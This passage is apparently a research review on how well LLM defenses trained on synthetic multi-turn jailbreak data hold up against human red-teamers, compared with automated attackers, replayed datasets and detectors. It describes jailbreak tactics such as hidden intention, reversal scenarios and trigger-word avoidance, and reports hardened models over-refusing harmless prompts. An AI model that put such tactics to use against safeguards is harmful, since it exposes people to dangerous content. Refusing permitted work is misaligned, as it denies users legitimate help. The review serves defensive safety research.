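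In other automated tests, multi-turn attacks also succeed more often than single-turn ones. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares the two on the same kinds of harmful request and finds that the gap grows with the number of turns. A similar gap persists in much newer models. When Cisco tested 15 of them, the success rate rose from 2.7% for single-turn attacks to 24.7% for multi-turn ones against GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). There are exceptions, such as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which did worse on single-turn attacks.

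Multi-turn attacks may succeed more because of what the messages say than because they are spread over several turns. According to *M2S*, the conversations that Scale's red-teamers wrote still work on various models after being combined into a single message, and sometimes work better. This fits what Bullwinkel and colleagues found when they pasted whole Crescendo conversations into one message. The red-teamers may have needed several turns to discover what would work, even if the finished attack didn't need them. The six automated attacks each sent a single message and rarely produced anything comparable against RR and LAT.

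The limits on effort are harder to compare because half an hour of a person's time doesn't convert into computing steps. Li and colleagues note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. The half-hour limit also makes the red-teamers weaker than some real attackers, who can spend weeks seeking one piece of information. Scale's red-teamers had to work through 240 unrelated requests.

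Temperature can matter a good deal when an attacker can retry. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models and collected 49 replies to each at every setting. At most settings about 20% of the individual replies were harmful. Raising the temperature barely changed that figure, but it increased the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to many that otherwise had almost none, and 49 tries are enough to make a small chance a likely success. In another of their tests, repeating unmodified requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 produced a harmful reply for 83% of them.

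Scale's red-teamers could set the temperature no higher than 1.0 and had limited time, so they would have gained less from this. One of them reported seeing no big differences between the temperature settings. Still, the study can't separate how much of their success came from well-chosen messages and how much came from the chance variation in sampling another response.

The judging process disadvantaged the human red-teamers. After human reviewers approved a conversation, GPT-4o judged it too, and it rejected between 6% and 12% of them, depending on the defense. These rejections counted as failures. Without this filter, the human success rates would have been roughly 58% for RR, 85% for LAT, 93% for DERTA and 77% for CYGNET. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o judged first, and a person then checked the 464 replies it had flagged. The researchers also checked 100 replies that GPT-4o had judged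 harmless and found no harmful ones. The difference in judging therefore can't explain why people did better, and if anything it makes the gap look smaller than it was.

### What the study leaves open

Li and colleagues don't report how often the red-teamers succeeded against ordinary Llama 3 8B, so we can't tell how much any of the defenses reduced human success. RR's 51.7% could be a big improvement on the original model or hardly any. The closest thing to a baseline is one red-teamer's remark that LAT was only slightly harder to break than normal Llama 3.

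Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, on the original Llama as a baseline. It succeeded only slightly less often against RR than against the original. RR's training on single-turn examples therefore did little to protect against gradual escalation.

This evidence doesn't settle how well a model trained on synthetic escalation attacks would resist human attackers. Scale's result has two plausible explanations, and they lead to opposite predictions. The defenses may have failed because their training had not prepared them for hostile conversations. Synthetic multi-turn data would then supply much of what was missing, and a model trained on it should resist people considerably better. But if the defenses failed because people adapt, people would also get past the new training by switching to attacks it didn't cover.

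Crescendo's success against RR favors the first explanation, since a program with fixed instructions got through about as often as skilled people did. What the red-teamers wrote about their work also hints at the second. One had relied on a particular trick to break CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and soon came up with a replacement. A synthetic attacker with fixed instructions might have kept trying the old trick.

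Results from one small model may not extend to others. All four defenses were built on Llama 3 8B, so they may share weaknesses that came from it. Li and colleagues noticed that several tactics worked against all four and took this as a sign that different defenses share vulnerabilities, but a common base model would produce the same pattern.

### Later tests with live attackers

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have reported how often live human attackers succeed against a model trained with synthetic escalation conversations. The developers of such models have mostly relied on automated tests. Rahman and colleagues, for example, used 12 benchmarks to assess the models they trained on XGuard-Train. Nasr and colleagues later ran a prize competition in which people attacked a range of defenses, but the targets were models using software tools, and the competition wasn't designed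 to test escalation training.

The nearest case comes from Microsoft, at about the same time as the Scale study. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how one team trained the company's Phi-3 family of small models, a separate group of red-teamers attacked them, and the first team built new training data to fix the problems the red-teamers had found. They repeated this cycle several times, using both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

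Some of the attacks were automated, with GPT-4 playing a user who asks for harmful content over several turns. In others, red-teamers worked by hand, either escalating gradually in the style of Crescendo or getting the model to agree to a series of small things before making the harmful request. Humans were therefore attacking models that had already received some training in response to human multi-turn attacks, which was not the case in the Scale study.

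Microsoft reports that the process reduced harmful replies by 75% on average. It measured this on prompts used by the red-teamers, whose findings had also shaped the training data. The reduction is therefore mainly evidence that the fixes worked on problems the team already knew about. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) cautions that the underlying percentages of harmful replies are high because the red-teamers were trying to draw out such replies through multi-turn conversations.

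Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the family, gives a better idea of what human attackers could still do. According to the technical report, it went through the same red-teaming process and had the same safety data, with slightly more examples. Fluent speakers then attacked it by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but a multi-turn role-play got past it in all four languages and elicited violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech.

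That result suggests that a few rounds of fixes may not be enough, but the evidence is limited. Microsoft gives no success rate for the role-play, and it isn't clear whether earlier rounds had trained the model against anything similar. The safety data also differed from the kind at issue here. It came from public datasets, some with replies rewritten by GPT-4, and from new examples aimed at particular findings. Microsoft doesn't describe it as escalation attacks written by a synthetic attacker.

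The missing experiment could have the same people attack Llama 3 8B before and after it is trained on XGuard-Train. In Scale's procedure, the first attempts on all 240 requests take at most 120 hours per model. First attempts on both versions would therefore take at most 240 hours, no more than Scale spent on its 43 biosecurity questions.

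## What human attackers do differently

Until someone runs that experiment, the best clue to its outcome is how human attacks differ from the synthetic ones used in training. Developers could remove some differences by giving the synthetic attacker more attempts or a better design. Any that remained would still be a reason to doubt that the training protects against human attackers.

### The tactics

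Li and colleagues published successful attacks from their study as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. It has 537 conversations with 2,912 messages, or about 5.4 messages each. The red-teamers labeled every conversation with one of seven tactics, using a scheme that Scale AI had developed over dozens of commercial projects.

| Tactic | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks openly for the harmful thing |
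| Echoing | Gets the model to repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement |
| Hidden intention | Sends messages that look harmless one by one but add up to a harmful request |
| Injection | Supplies specific input to force a particular result in the reply |
| Obfuscation | Buries the harmful part among harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data |
| Output format | Asks for the reply in a particular style or format |
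| Request framing | Puts the request in a context that makes it seem acceptable, such as fiction or an emergency |

Hidden intention is the tactic closest to gradual escalation. Li and colleagues single it out, along with obfuscation and direct requests, as effective against all four defenses. The dataset contains only successes, so it can't show how often each tactic failed. The labels also simplify what people did, because a red-teamer who combined several tactics had to choose the main one. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected tactics from real users' jailbreaks, found that rarer tactics often appeared together with common ones. Even the 20 most common groups of tactics made up a small fraction of the total.

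Most of the successful attacks took more than one turn, both on HarmBench and on the biosecurity questions (85.7%). *M2S* suggests that only a minority of tactics depend on the exchange, including some that build on an earlier refusal. These are the tactics synthetic data is most likely to lack, since its conversations usually end when the model refuses.

Under Scale's scheme, most of SafeMTData would count as hidden intention and the Red Queen data as request framing. Neither attack was designed to produce obfuscation, which worked on all four defenses, but developers could add it to synthetic data without involving any people. The successful human conversations are about as long as the synthetic ones, so length isn't an obvious gap.

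Human attackers often use ordinary persuasion. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026) reports on research suggesting that models may be vulnerable to the same techniques that influence people. These techniques are well documented, so a synthetic attacker can use them too.

Synthetic data may be narrow partly because of who makes it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or use attack datasets. Nineteen had focused on single-turn attacks and three on multi-turn attacks. All had a computer science background, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside the field. One interviewee used a language model to cover many topics and people to supply subtler attacks.

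Human and automated attackers may also behave differently because they receive different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 human red-teaming exercises and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people usually begin with the objective and often list things not to do. Instructions for models usually assign a role and a goal, and often tell the model that no ethical limits apply. The paper also reports an experiment over 22,500 attacks that kept the attacking model fixed and changed only its instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they explicitly defined it. The experiment had no human attackers, but it shows that some apparent differences between attackers could come from their instructions.

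### Adaptivity

Nasr and colleagues describe human red-teaming as a loop in which the attacker proposes a message, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts, and updates the strategy after seeing how the defense behaved. Scale's red-teamers described a similar process in an optional survey after the study.

The red-teamers recovered from refusals differently depending on the defense. With DERTA, they could often talk the model back into helping. If an RR model produced any gibberish, they had to branch off from its last normal reply or start over. LAT tended to cut a harmful reply short and then refuse further questions, even harmless ones. One red-teamer suspected that LAT was still influenced by messages that branching had supposedly deleted, and sometimes chatted about an unrelated subject before trying again, without knowing whether it helped.

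The red-teamers also learned from failed attempts. One asked RR simple questions to find out which words triggered the gibberish, then avoided those words in a new conversation. A judge that checked only for harmful replies would not have flagged the first conversation.

These habits go back to the first months of ChatGPT. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, recruiting first from those most active in online discussions of jailbreaks. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques, of which escalation was one. Interviewees also restarted conversations that had gone off course, regenerated replies, changed the temperature, and asked the model itself how to improve a prompt. Most of their planning happened during the attack. Many of the techniques had stopped working on popular models by the time the study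 was published, but the way people searched for them is less likely to have changed.

Synthetic attackers can already do most of this. PAIR, one of the six automated attacks in the Scale study, revises its message in response to the target and succeeds in about twenty queries, according to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026). Crescendo can go back a turn and try something else. DialTree, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, goes further, changing strategy by the fourth turn in an example from *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025).

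Gradual escalation also appeared during DialTree's training. That weakens the claim in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) that some human discoveries, including multi-turn attacks, don't emerge naturally from automated methods. It doesn't refute the claim, since DialTree's language model may have learned the tactic from human-written text.

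Synthetic attackers often remember less from one attack to the next than people do. Panfilov and colleagues ran four automated attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with up to 25 steps per attack. The attacker saw its earlier messages, the target's replies and a judge's feedback, but each harmful request was a separate run, so it lost whatever it had learned about the target when the next one began. Scale's human red-teamers attacked the same defense repeatedly and kept using what worked.

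Whether automated attackers share what they learn is also a design choice. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), many automated attackers share a database of strategies and a leaderboard. The strongest attacking model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, consulted the leaderboard more often than weaker models and moved to promising strategies sooner. Those attackers were attempting prompt injection, but other kinds of attack could use a shared memory too.

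### Persistence

The average times for successful attacks in the Scale study understate people's persistence because they leave out failed attempts. In the biosecurity experiment, the 22 successful attempts took 20.5 minutes each on average, which adds up to about seven and a half of the red-teamers' 240 hours. The red-teamers seem to have spent nearly all of their time on attempts that failed.

Most of the amateurs Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Many of them kept going out of curiosity and for fun, and they stopped when the output seemed good enough.

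A much larger record comes from Dreadnode, a security company that runs online challenges in attacking language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. They spent a median of 22 minutes on the challenges they solved and 42 minutes on the ones they didn't. The challenges were puzzles, such as extracting protected information, so the figures don't carry over to gradual escalation. But they show that people who keep trying can often reach a goal even when very few of their attempts succeed.

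People don't necessarily get better at attacking with practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. As a group, the participants neither ran out of ideas nor became noticeably more efficient.

How long a synthetic attacker persists depends mostly on the limit its developers set. ActorAttack stops after five messages and X-Teaming after seven turns. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, gets up to 200 user turns per scenario and can spread them over several conversations, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Shade's training included techniques from the Gray Swan Arena, where people compete to break models, so some of its skill comes from humans. Human attackers' time limits also vary, from thirty minutes to two weeks in the exercises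 that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Scale's limit of half an hour per attempt is at the bottom of that range.

A bigger budget won't help an attacking model that gives up, like the one in *ADVERSA* that sometimes refused to continue. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the safety training from their attacking models before the tests. A developer who wants persistence in the training data also has to keep failed messages, such as red-teamers' abandoned branches and the messages ActorAttack deletes. These contain the behavior a defense needs to train against, and a record of finished conversations can leave them out.

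### Tactics that suit one model

The survey of Scale's red-teamers also shows how much their methods depended on the target. One tactic they mention is a reversal scenario, a form of request framing in which the attacker tells the model that its usual rules are reversed.

| Defense | Reported to work well | Reported to work badly |
|---|---|---|
| RR | Avoiding trigger words, hidden intention | Direct requests, aggressive tactics |
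| DERTA | Reversal scenarios, sometimes direct requests | Fiction, according to one red-teamer |
| LAT | Playing innocent, asking for a particular genre or tone | Reversal scenarios |
| CYGNET | Disguised input, reversal scenarios, direct requests | Fiction and persuasion |

One red-teamer's favorite tactic against CYGNET, reversal scenarios, stopped working on LAT. The red-teamer switched to requesting a particular tone and reported that this worked on LAT every time, but nobody tested it on CYGNET.

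The entries in the table are opinions from a handful of people, and some of them conflict. One red-teamer had a lot of success with fiction on LAT, while another found LAT unusually resistant to it. One thought CYGNET was easy to break with direct requests, but others found it exhausting. Some apparent weaknesses of a model may therefore reflect the attacker's skill with a particular tactic. Several people attacking the same model will find more of its weaknesses than any one of them would alone.

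Human attackers also learn from one another. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed picked up ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and even professional red-teamers built their collections of techniques partly from such posts. Interviewees said that individual prompts could easily stop working when the developer updated the model. Success therefore depended on a feel for what a particular model would do. In the prompt-injection competition, participants could take a strategy that had worked on one model and adapt it to another.

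A program can also find a model's particular weaknesses. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an automated planner that chooses among several attack methods and shifts its effort toward those that work on the current target. The planner dropped one method against two of five defending models after poor early results, but the same method succeeded 66.7% of the time against another. The planner could only choose among existing methods, whereas the red-teamer facing LAT came up with a new one.

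A hardened model can also have quirks that its training data couldn't cover. RR responded to trigger words with gibberish, but the original Llama didn't, so conversations recorded with the original couldn't have shown an attacker learning to avoid those words. Another round of attacks and training may produce new quirks. This limitation is inherent, but it applies equally to human attackers and to synthetic ones that arrive after training.

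### Where people do worse

Human attacks are expensive. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of prompt injection, paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of work by seven expert red-teamers. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model, or about $52 per success. XGuard-Train has 30,695 conversations. If people wrote that many at the same hourly rate, taking 15 minutes for each, the work would take about 7,700 hours and cost more than $1 million, before counting failed attempts. Most academic groups couldn't afford this, though a large AI company could.

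People also vary widely in skill and effort. Of Dreadnode's users, 41.1% never solved a challenge. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698. A small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of the prompt-injection competition. A success rate for "human attackers" therefore depends heavily on who took part, and an average can hide the few attackers it is most important to stop.

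A lack of specialized knowledge can also limit human attackers. Scale's red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, and they struggled to write successful attacks on biosecurity questions within half an hour. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in the subject to recover highly technical information. On harassment requests, by contrast, people were more successful than automated attacks.

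Human attackers also tend to miss inputs that no one would naturally write. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated attacks with access to a model's weights can find strange but highly effective text by optimization. In the Scale study, however, the two attacks of this kind succeeded on at most 2.9% of requests against RR and LAT, though they reached 23.8% and 35.0% against DERTA. A defense trained only on fluent conversation may still be open to such inputs, but human attackers exploit a different weakness.

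Human attackers may become less effective as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues found that automated attacks usually succeeded much less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They treated a human as an attacker with a fixed score of 89.8% and predicted that people's success would keep falling as models improve. They based this prediction on attacks by language models, and one test score is a crude measure of a person's skill at persuasion.

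It also assumes that people attack without help. One of Scale's red-teamers was already using a second chatbot in 2024 to write fake scholarly articles that made the attacks on CYGNET more convincing. Dreadnode's users used automation on a challenge in 347 cases, and in 187 of those the same person also attacked by hand. Such attackers can improve as the models they use improve.

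## Human conversations replayed against other models

Resending the messages people wrote in earlier attacks is cheaper than hiring red-teamers for every new model. These messages usually come from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, the dataset from the study by Li and colleagues.

On legal advice, Li and colleagues removed many conversations about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity from the public version. They also removed every model reply, leaving only the user's messages and any system messages (background instructions to the model). They offered this version for testing models and for training automated attackers.

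### How a replayed test works

The tester sends the first recorded message to a new model, leaves the model's reply in the conversation, sends the second recorded message, and continues to the end. In the notation used earlier, the reply at turn *t* is

*r′_t* = M′(*q_t* | *H′_{t−1}*).

Each message *q_t* comes from the recorded human conversation, but the history *H′* contains the new model's replies. The success rate here is the share of conversations in which the new model gives a harmful answer.

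Suppose someone records the conversation about the detective novel and replays it against a second chatbot. If that chatbot declines to describe where the guests were, the last message is still a question about which of those alibis is flawed, though the chatbot gave none. The attack fails, but a person would have noticed the problem and asked something else.

*MultiBreak* gives some idea of how much the target's replies matter. GPT-4.1-mini rated how naturally conversations flowed, from 0 to 1. Red Queen's scripted conversations scored 0.995 when GPT-4.1-mini was also the target, but 0.784 when the target was Llama 3.1 8B, which often gives short refusals. ActorAttack's score also fell, from 0.879 to 0.756, and the paper classes it as an attack that writes its messages during the conversation, so fixed scripts can't be the only reason for the drop.

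### Defenses trained on synthetic conversations

No published defense trained on SafeMTData, XGuard-Train or the Red Queen data appears to have reported a success rate on the human conversations. Lu and colleagues tested models trained on SafeMTData against three automated attacks, and Miah and colleagues tested TRACE against seven. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defense that involves no training, also tests it only against automated attacks.

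The nearest available result comes from MultiBreak, a collection of 10,389 machine-written conversations. MultiBreak tested X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues' own defense, which combines the RR loss with a term that separates harmful requests from harmless ones on similar subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, X-Boundary reduced the attacks' success rate on the first attempt from 62.1% to 18.1%. NBF-LLM, a filter that checks whether a conversation has drifted outside a region learned as safe, reduced it to 24.0%.

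X-Boundary's protection therefore extended to conversations from a different source, but it may be weaker on the human dataset. *MultiBreak* reports that both defenses did best on weapons, fraud and cyber intrusion, and worst on adult content, harmful speech and advice in regulated fields such as medicine. Li and colleagues removed many conversations about weapons and cybersecurity from the public version of the human dataset, so it has fewer conversations on topics these defenses handle best.

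MultiBreak replayed the human conversations against ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the model that TRACE and one of the XGuard-Train models started from. About half the conversations succeeded on the first attempt (48.8% according to one judge and 51.2% according to another). To complete the missing comparison, someone would only have to send the same 2,912 messages to the hardened versions.

### Human and machine-written conversations compared

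MultiBreak began partly with human attacks. It took 2,201 conversations from five existing datasets, including Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks and Red Queen, and trained three open models to write similar ones. It then tested the new conversations on four other open models and kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of target-judge combinations. A rewriting model revised the borderline cases, and the three attacker models then trained on the successful conversations and wrote more.

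For comparison, they also replayed the human conversations that had more than one turn. The table gives the share of conversations that succeeded on the first attempt.

| Target | Human, Llama Guard judge | MultiBreak, Llama Guard judge | Human, GPT-4o-mini judge | MultiBreak, GPT-4o-mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.3% | 83.3% | 4.8% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.7% | 81.1% | 16.8% | 48.0% |
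| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 68.2% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.2% | 74.8% | 70.1% | 80.4% |

With Llama Guard as judge, the machine-written conversations beat the human ones by 54.0 percentage points on the DeepSeek model and by 34.6 on GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, those leads shrink to 21.8 and 10.3 points, and on Gemini the lead almost disappears.

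Neither judge is reliable on every target. On a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies to MultiBreak, the GPT judge agreed with human labels only 13.4% of the time, even though it never flagged a reply that people considered harmless. At most 13.4% of the sample was therefore harmless, and the GPT judge missed nearly all of the harmful replies. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 77.2% of the time but flagged 60% of the harmless replies. Because people labeled most of the sample harmful, the high MultiBreak rate on this model is plausible. The size of the gap between MultiBreak and the human conversations is less certain, because the check didn't cover replies to the human conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, two newer judges each gave at least one of the older datasets a higher success rate than MultiBreak.

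Even a correctly measured gap wouldn't show that machines are better attackers than people. MultiBreak kept conversations that worked unchanged on several models, which gives them an advantage when they are replayed against other models. It also used the same two judges to select and score the conversations, so those that exploited a judge's mistakes were more likely to be kept. The human red-teamers only had to break one particular defense, and they could use its replies to do so.

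The topics also differ. Advice in regulated fields makes up about a quarter of MultiBreak but isn't one of the subject areas in the requests given to Scale's red-teamers. The MultiBreak paper lists high-risk medical and financial advice among the categories with the highest success rates.

### Detectors tested on human conversations

A detector only has to decide whether a conversation is an attack, so researchers can test it on recorded messages without collecting replies. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* adapts GradSafe, a detector designed for single messages. GradSafe pairs a message with a short agreeing reply, such as "Sure", and calculates how the model's weights would change to make that reply more likely. The more this change resembles the average change for known harmful prompts, the higher the message scores.

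The researchers ran the detector on all 537 human conversations, using Llama 3.1 8B. They scored up to three consecutive user messages at a time and took the highest score in each conversation. The results below are given as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Attacks | Harmless conversations | AUC |
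|---|---|---|
| 537 human conversations | 183 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 |
| 537 human conversations | 2,000 from real users | 0.76 |
| 149 successful Crescendo conversations | 2,000 from real users | 0.31 |

The first two rows use the same attacks, so the whole difference comes from the harmless conversations. The ones Gemini wrote were polished and mostly short, while the real ones included role-play, sensitive questions and some jailbreak templates. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Scoring one message at a time worked better, with an AUC of 0.81 against the real conversations. Even then, a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations caught only about half of the human attacks.

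With one-message scoring, injection and request framing were the easiest tactics to detect (both about 0.90), and direct requests were the hardest (0.76). The detector's performance also depended heavily on the model whose weights it used, and with Qwen 2.5 7B, no setting exceeded 0.59.

Crescendo's messages scored lower than ordinary conversation. The researchers attribute this to the messages' neutral, formal language and to the harmful content being left to the model's reply, which the detector never reads. Length may also contribute, because a conversation with more messages has more chances to produce a high score. The successful Crescendo conversations had a median of three user messages, while the harmless ones matched the length of the longer human attacks. Still, a detector that does reasonably well on human attacks can fail completely on synthetic ones, so there is little reason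 to assume that a detector that succeeds on synthetic attacks will also succeed on human ones.

Only a few detector studies use the human conversations. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains guardrail models, which screen conversations for another model, on 779 conversations, half of them attacks. It uses 102 of the human attacks and 93 harmless conversations to run preliminary checks and compare ways of compressing a conversation into one message. Its main benchmark is a different dataset, SafeDialBench.

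Other detectors have high detection rates on mostly synthetic attacks. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that their detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. They generated more than half of the 5,856 attacks in their test, and none came from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports catching 90.7% of the attacks in SafeMTData. Neither figure can replace a test on human-written attacks.

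### Why a replayed score can mislead

A low success rate on replayed conversations can make a model look safer than it is, because the recorded attacker can't change tactics after a refusal. THRD is an extreme case because once it refuses a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. One refusal therefore blocks the rest of a recorded attack, but a human attacker could start a new conversation.

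Over-refusal can also lower the score, because a model that rejects the harmless opening questions may never reach the harmful one. Models trained on synthetic attacks may over-refuse in this way. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, its refusal rate on one set of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts rose from 13.7% to 57.3%. A replayed test of such a model needs a matching test on harmless conversations.

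The model may also have seen the attacks before. The dataset has been public since 2024, and its creators encouraged people to train on it. There is no evidence that any particular hardened model was trained on it, but exposure can also be indirect. For example, a model trained on MultiBreak has seen attacks partly modeled on the human ones. A low score could then reflect earlier exposure to these attacks rather than resistance to new ones from people.

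A replayed test can also make a model look worse than it would against typical attackers, because the dataset holds only attacks that succeeded against one of Scale's four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. The original study's success rates are how often people broke those models, while the 48.8% on Llama 3.1 8B is how often attacks that had worked on one model worked again on another, so comparing them doesn't show which model is safer. The same harmful request can also appear several times in the dataset, because red-teamers attacked all four defenses with the same list, so the success rate per conversation can differ from the rate per request.

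Replaying a recorded conversation many times doesn't reproduce a live attack, because a person would have rewritten the attacks that kept failing. With Llama Guard as judge, the share of human conversations that succeeded at least once on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.8% with one attempt to 77.5% with ten. If every conversation had the same independent 48.8% chance on each attempt, the share after ten would have been 99.9%. Some of the recorded attacks evidently have little chance of succeeding on this model, even when resent many times.

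Despite these problems, running the 2,912 messages through a hardened model would be worthwhile, especially if the attack success rate turned out to be high. If 40% of the conversations still succeeded, and a careful judge confirmed it, the synthetic training would have failed against messages that people wrote, even without the attackers adapting them to the hardened model. A rate of 5% would be much harder to interpret, because the training could work against people, or the red-teamers might have succeeded with different messages.

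## Automated attackers that were left out of training

The most common substitute for testing a hardened model with people is testing it with a held-out attacker, an automated method that wrote none of the training conversations. Developers use one because it can react to the model's replies, which a recorded attacker can't do. In published tests, hardening sometimes protects against a held-out attacker almost as well as against the one used in training, and sometimes doesn't protect against it at all.

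### Models trained on SafeMTData

ActorAttack generated the attacks in SafeMTData, so every other attack method counts as held out for a model trained on that dataset. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData and report these attack success rates, as shares of HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Ordinary Llama 3 8B | Trained on SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
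| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The training worked about as well against Crescendo as against ActorAttack, but it gave no protection against X-Teaming. X-Teaming's success rate rose from 85.5% to 91.8%, a small increase that could be chance. Rahman and colleagues had tuned X-Teaming to this hardened model, as a determined person would, using a separate set of requests to choose how many plans, turns and rewrites the attack would get.

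Lu and colleagues trained three models on SafeMTData, attacked them with Red Queen and Crescendo, and found that the defense carried over more. The attack figures below are the shares of attempts that succeeded before and after training. The last column is the share of prompts refused in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious.

| Model | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo | Harmless prompts refused |
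|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% → 19.5% | 25.0% → 0.5% | 34.0% → 8.0% | 13.7% → 57.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.0% → 21.0% | 39.5% → 6.0% | 62.0% → 18.0% | 5.6% → 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% → 37.5% | 49.5% → 22.0% | 40.0% → 18.0% | 13.0% → 58.7% |

The success rates of both held-out attacks fell by more than half on every model. Over-refusal could explain some of the drop, and Lu and colleagues warn that it makes the low success rates unreliable. But the results for their X-Boundary defense suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. X-Boundary used the same synthetic attacks and protected against Crescendo about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, or better, on two of the three models, while refusing only 15% to 29% of harmless prompts. On Llama, Crescendo succeeded 10% of the time against X-Boundary and 8% against ordinary fine-tuning.

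*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on SafeMTData. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 47.2% to 3.1%, and that of MUSE-A, a held-out attack that searches through possible conversations, fell from 51.6% to 9.4%. The paper's own attacker, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded more often than either, with a rate of 87.8% before the SafeMTData training and 28.3% after. The training also led to more harmful answers on one set of single-message tests, from 36.4% to 41.8% for disguised requests and from 3.9% to 9.0% for plain ones.

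### More variety or more attempts?

X-Teaming could have beaten SafeMTData because its attacks are more varied, or because it makes more of them. Its plans have a much higher diversity score than ActorAttack's (0.702 against 0.278). The gap is much smaller for the messages the attackers sent (0.466 against 0.288), and the target model sees only the messages.

Rahman and colleagues varied X-Teaming's settings against the Llama model trained on SafeMTData. With seven turns and no rewriting of failed messages, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of requests with 10 plans and 97.6% with 40, and 50 plans did no better. They took this as a sign that the attack needs enough different strategies. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 41 requests, so the increase would be from 29 requests to 40.

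Repeated attempts alone could produce the same increase. If every plan had the same independent chance *p* of success, then a 70.7% rate with 10 plans would mean

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.707, so *p* ≈ 11.6%.

Forty such plans would succeed on about 99% of requests (1 − (1 − 0.116)^40). The observed rate of 97.6% is lower by less than one request. The experiment therefore shows that using more plans helps, but not whether the differences between the plans contribute.

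Zhang and colleagues tested variety more directly by comparing two ways of writing attack messages while keeping the rest of the attack the same. X-Teaming's method used a new strategy for each run, while Crescendo's kept one strategy and relied on randomness to vary its conversations. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs and X-Teaming climbed more slowly, but they ended up about level. However, the target models had no special training against either attack. Switching strategies might be more valuable against a model that has learned to resist one of them.

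The number of attempts may also explain much of the difference between X-Teaming's 91.8% success rate and the 28.3% of He and colleagues' attacker, although the target models differed too. X-Teaming tried ten plans per request, while the other attacker normally got one conversation of up to five turns. If ten independent attempts each had a 28.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time, but the real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others.

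X-Teaming depends more on a large search than Crescendo does. When Zhang and colleagues set a limit of ten exchanges, X-Teaming's success rate on ordinary Llama 3 8B fell from 76.6% to 45.3% of requests, while Crescendo's fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%.

### XGuard-Train and its own generator

Rahman and colleagues ran both X-Teaming and ActorAttack against their three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are success rates per request.

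| Training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% |

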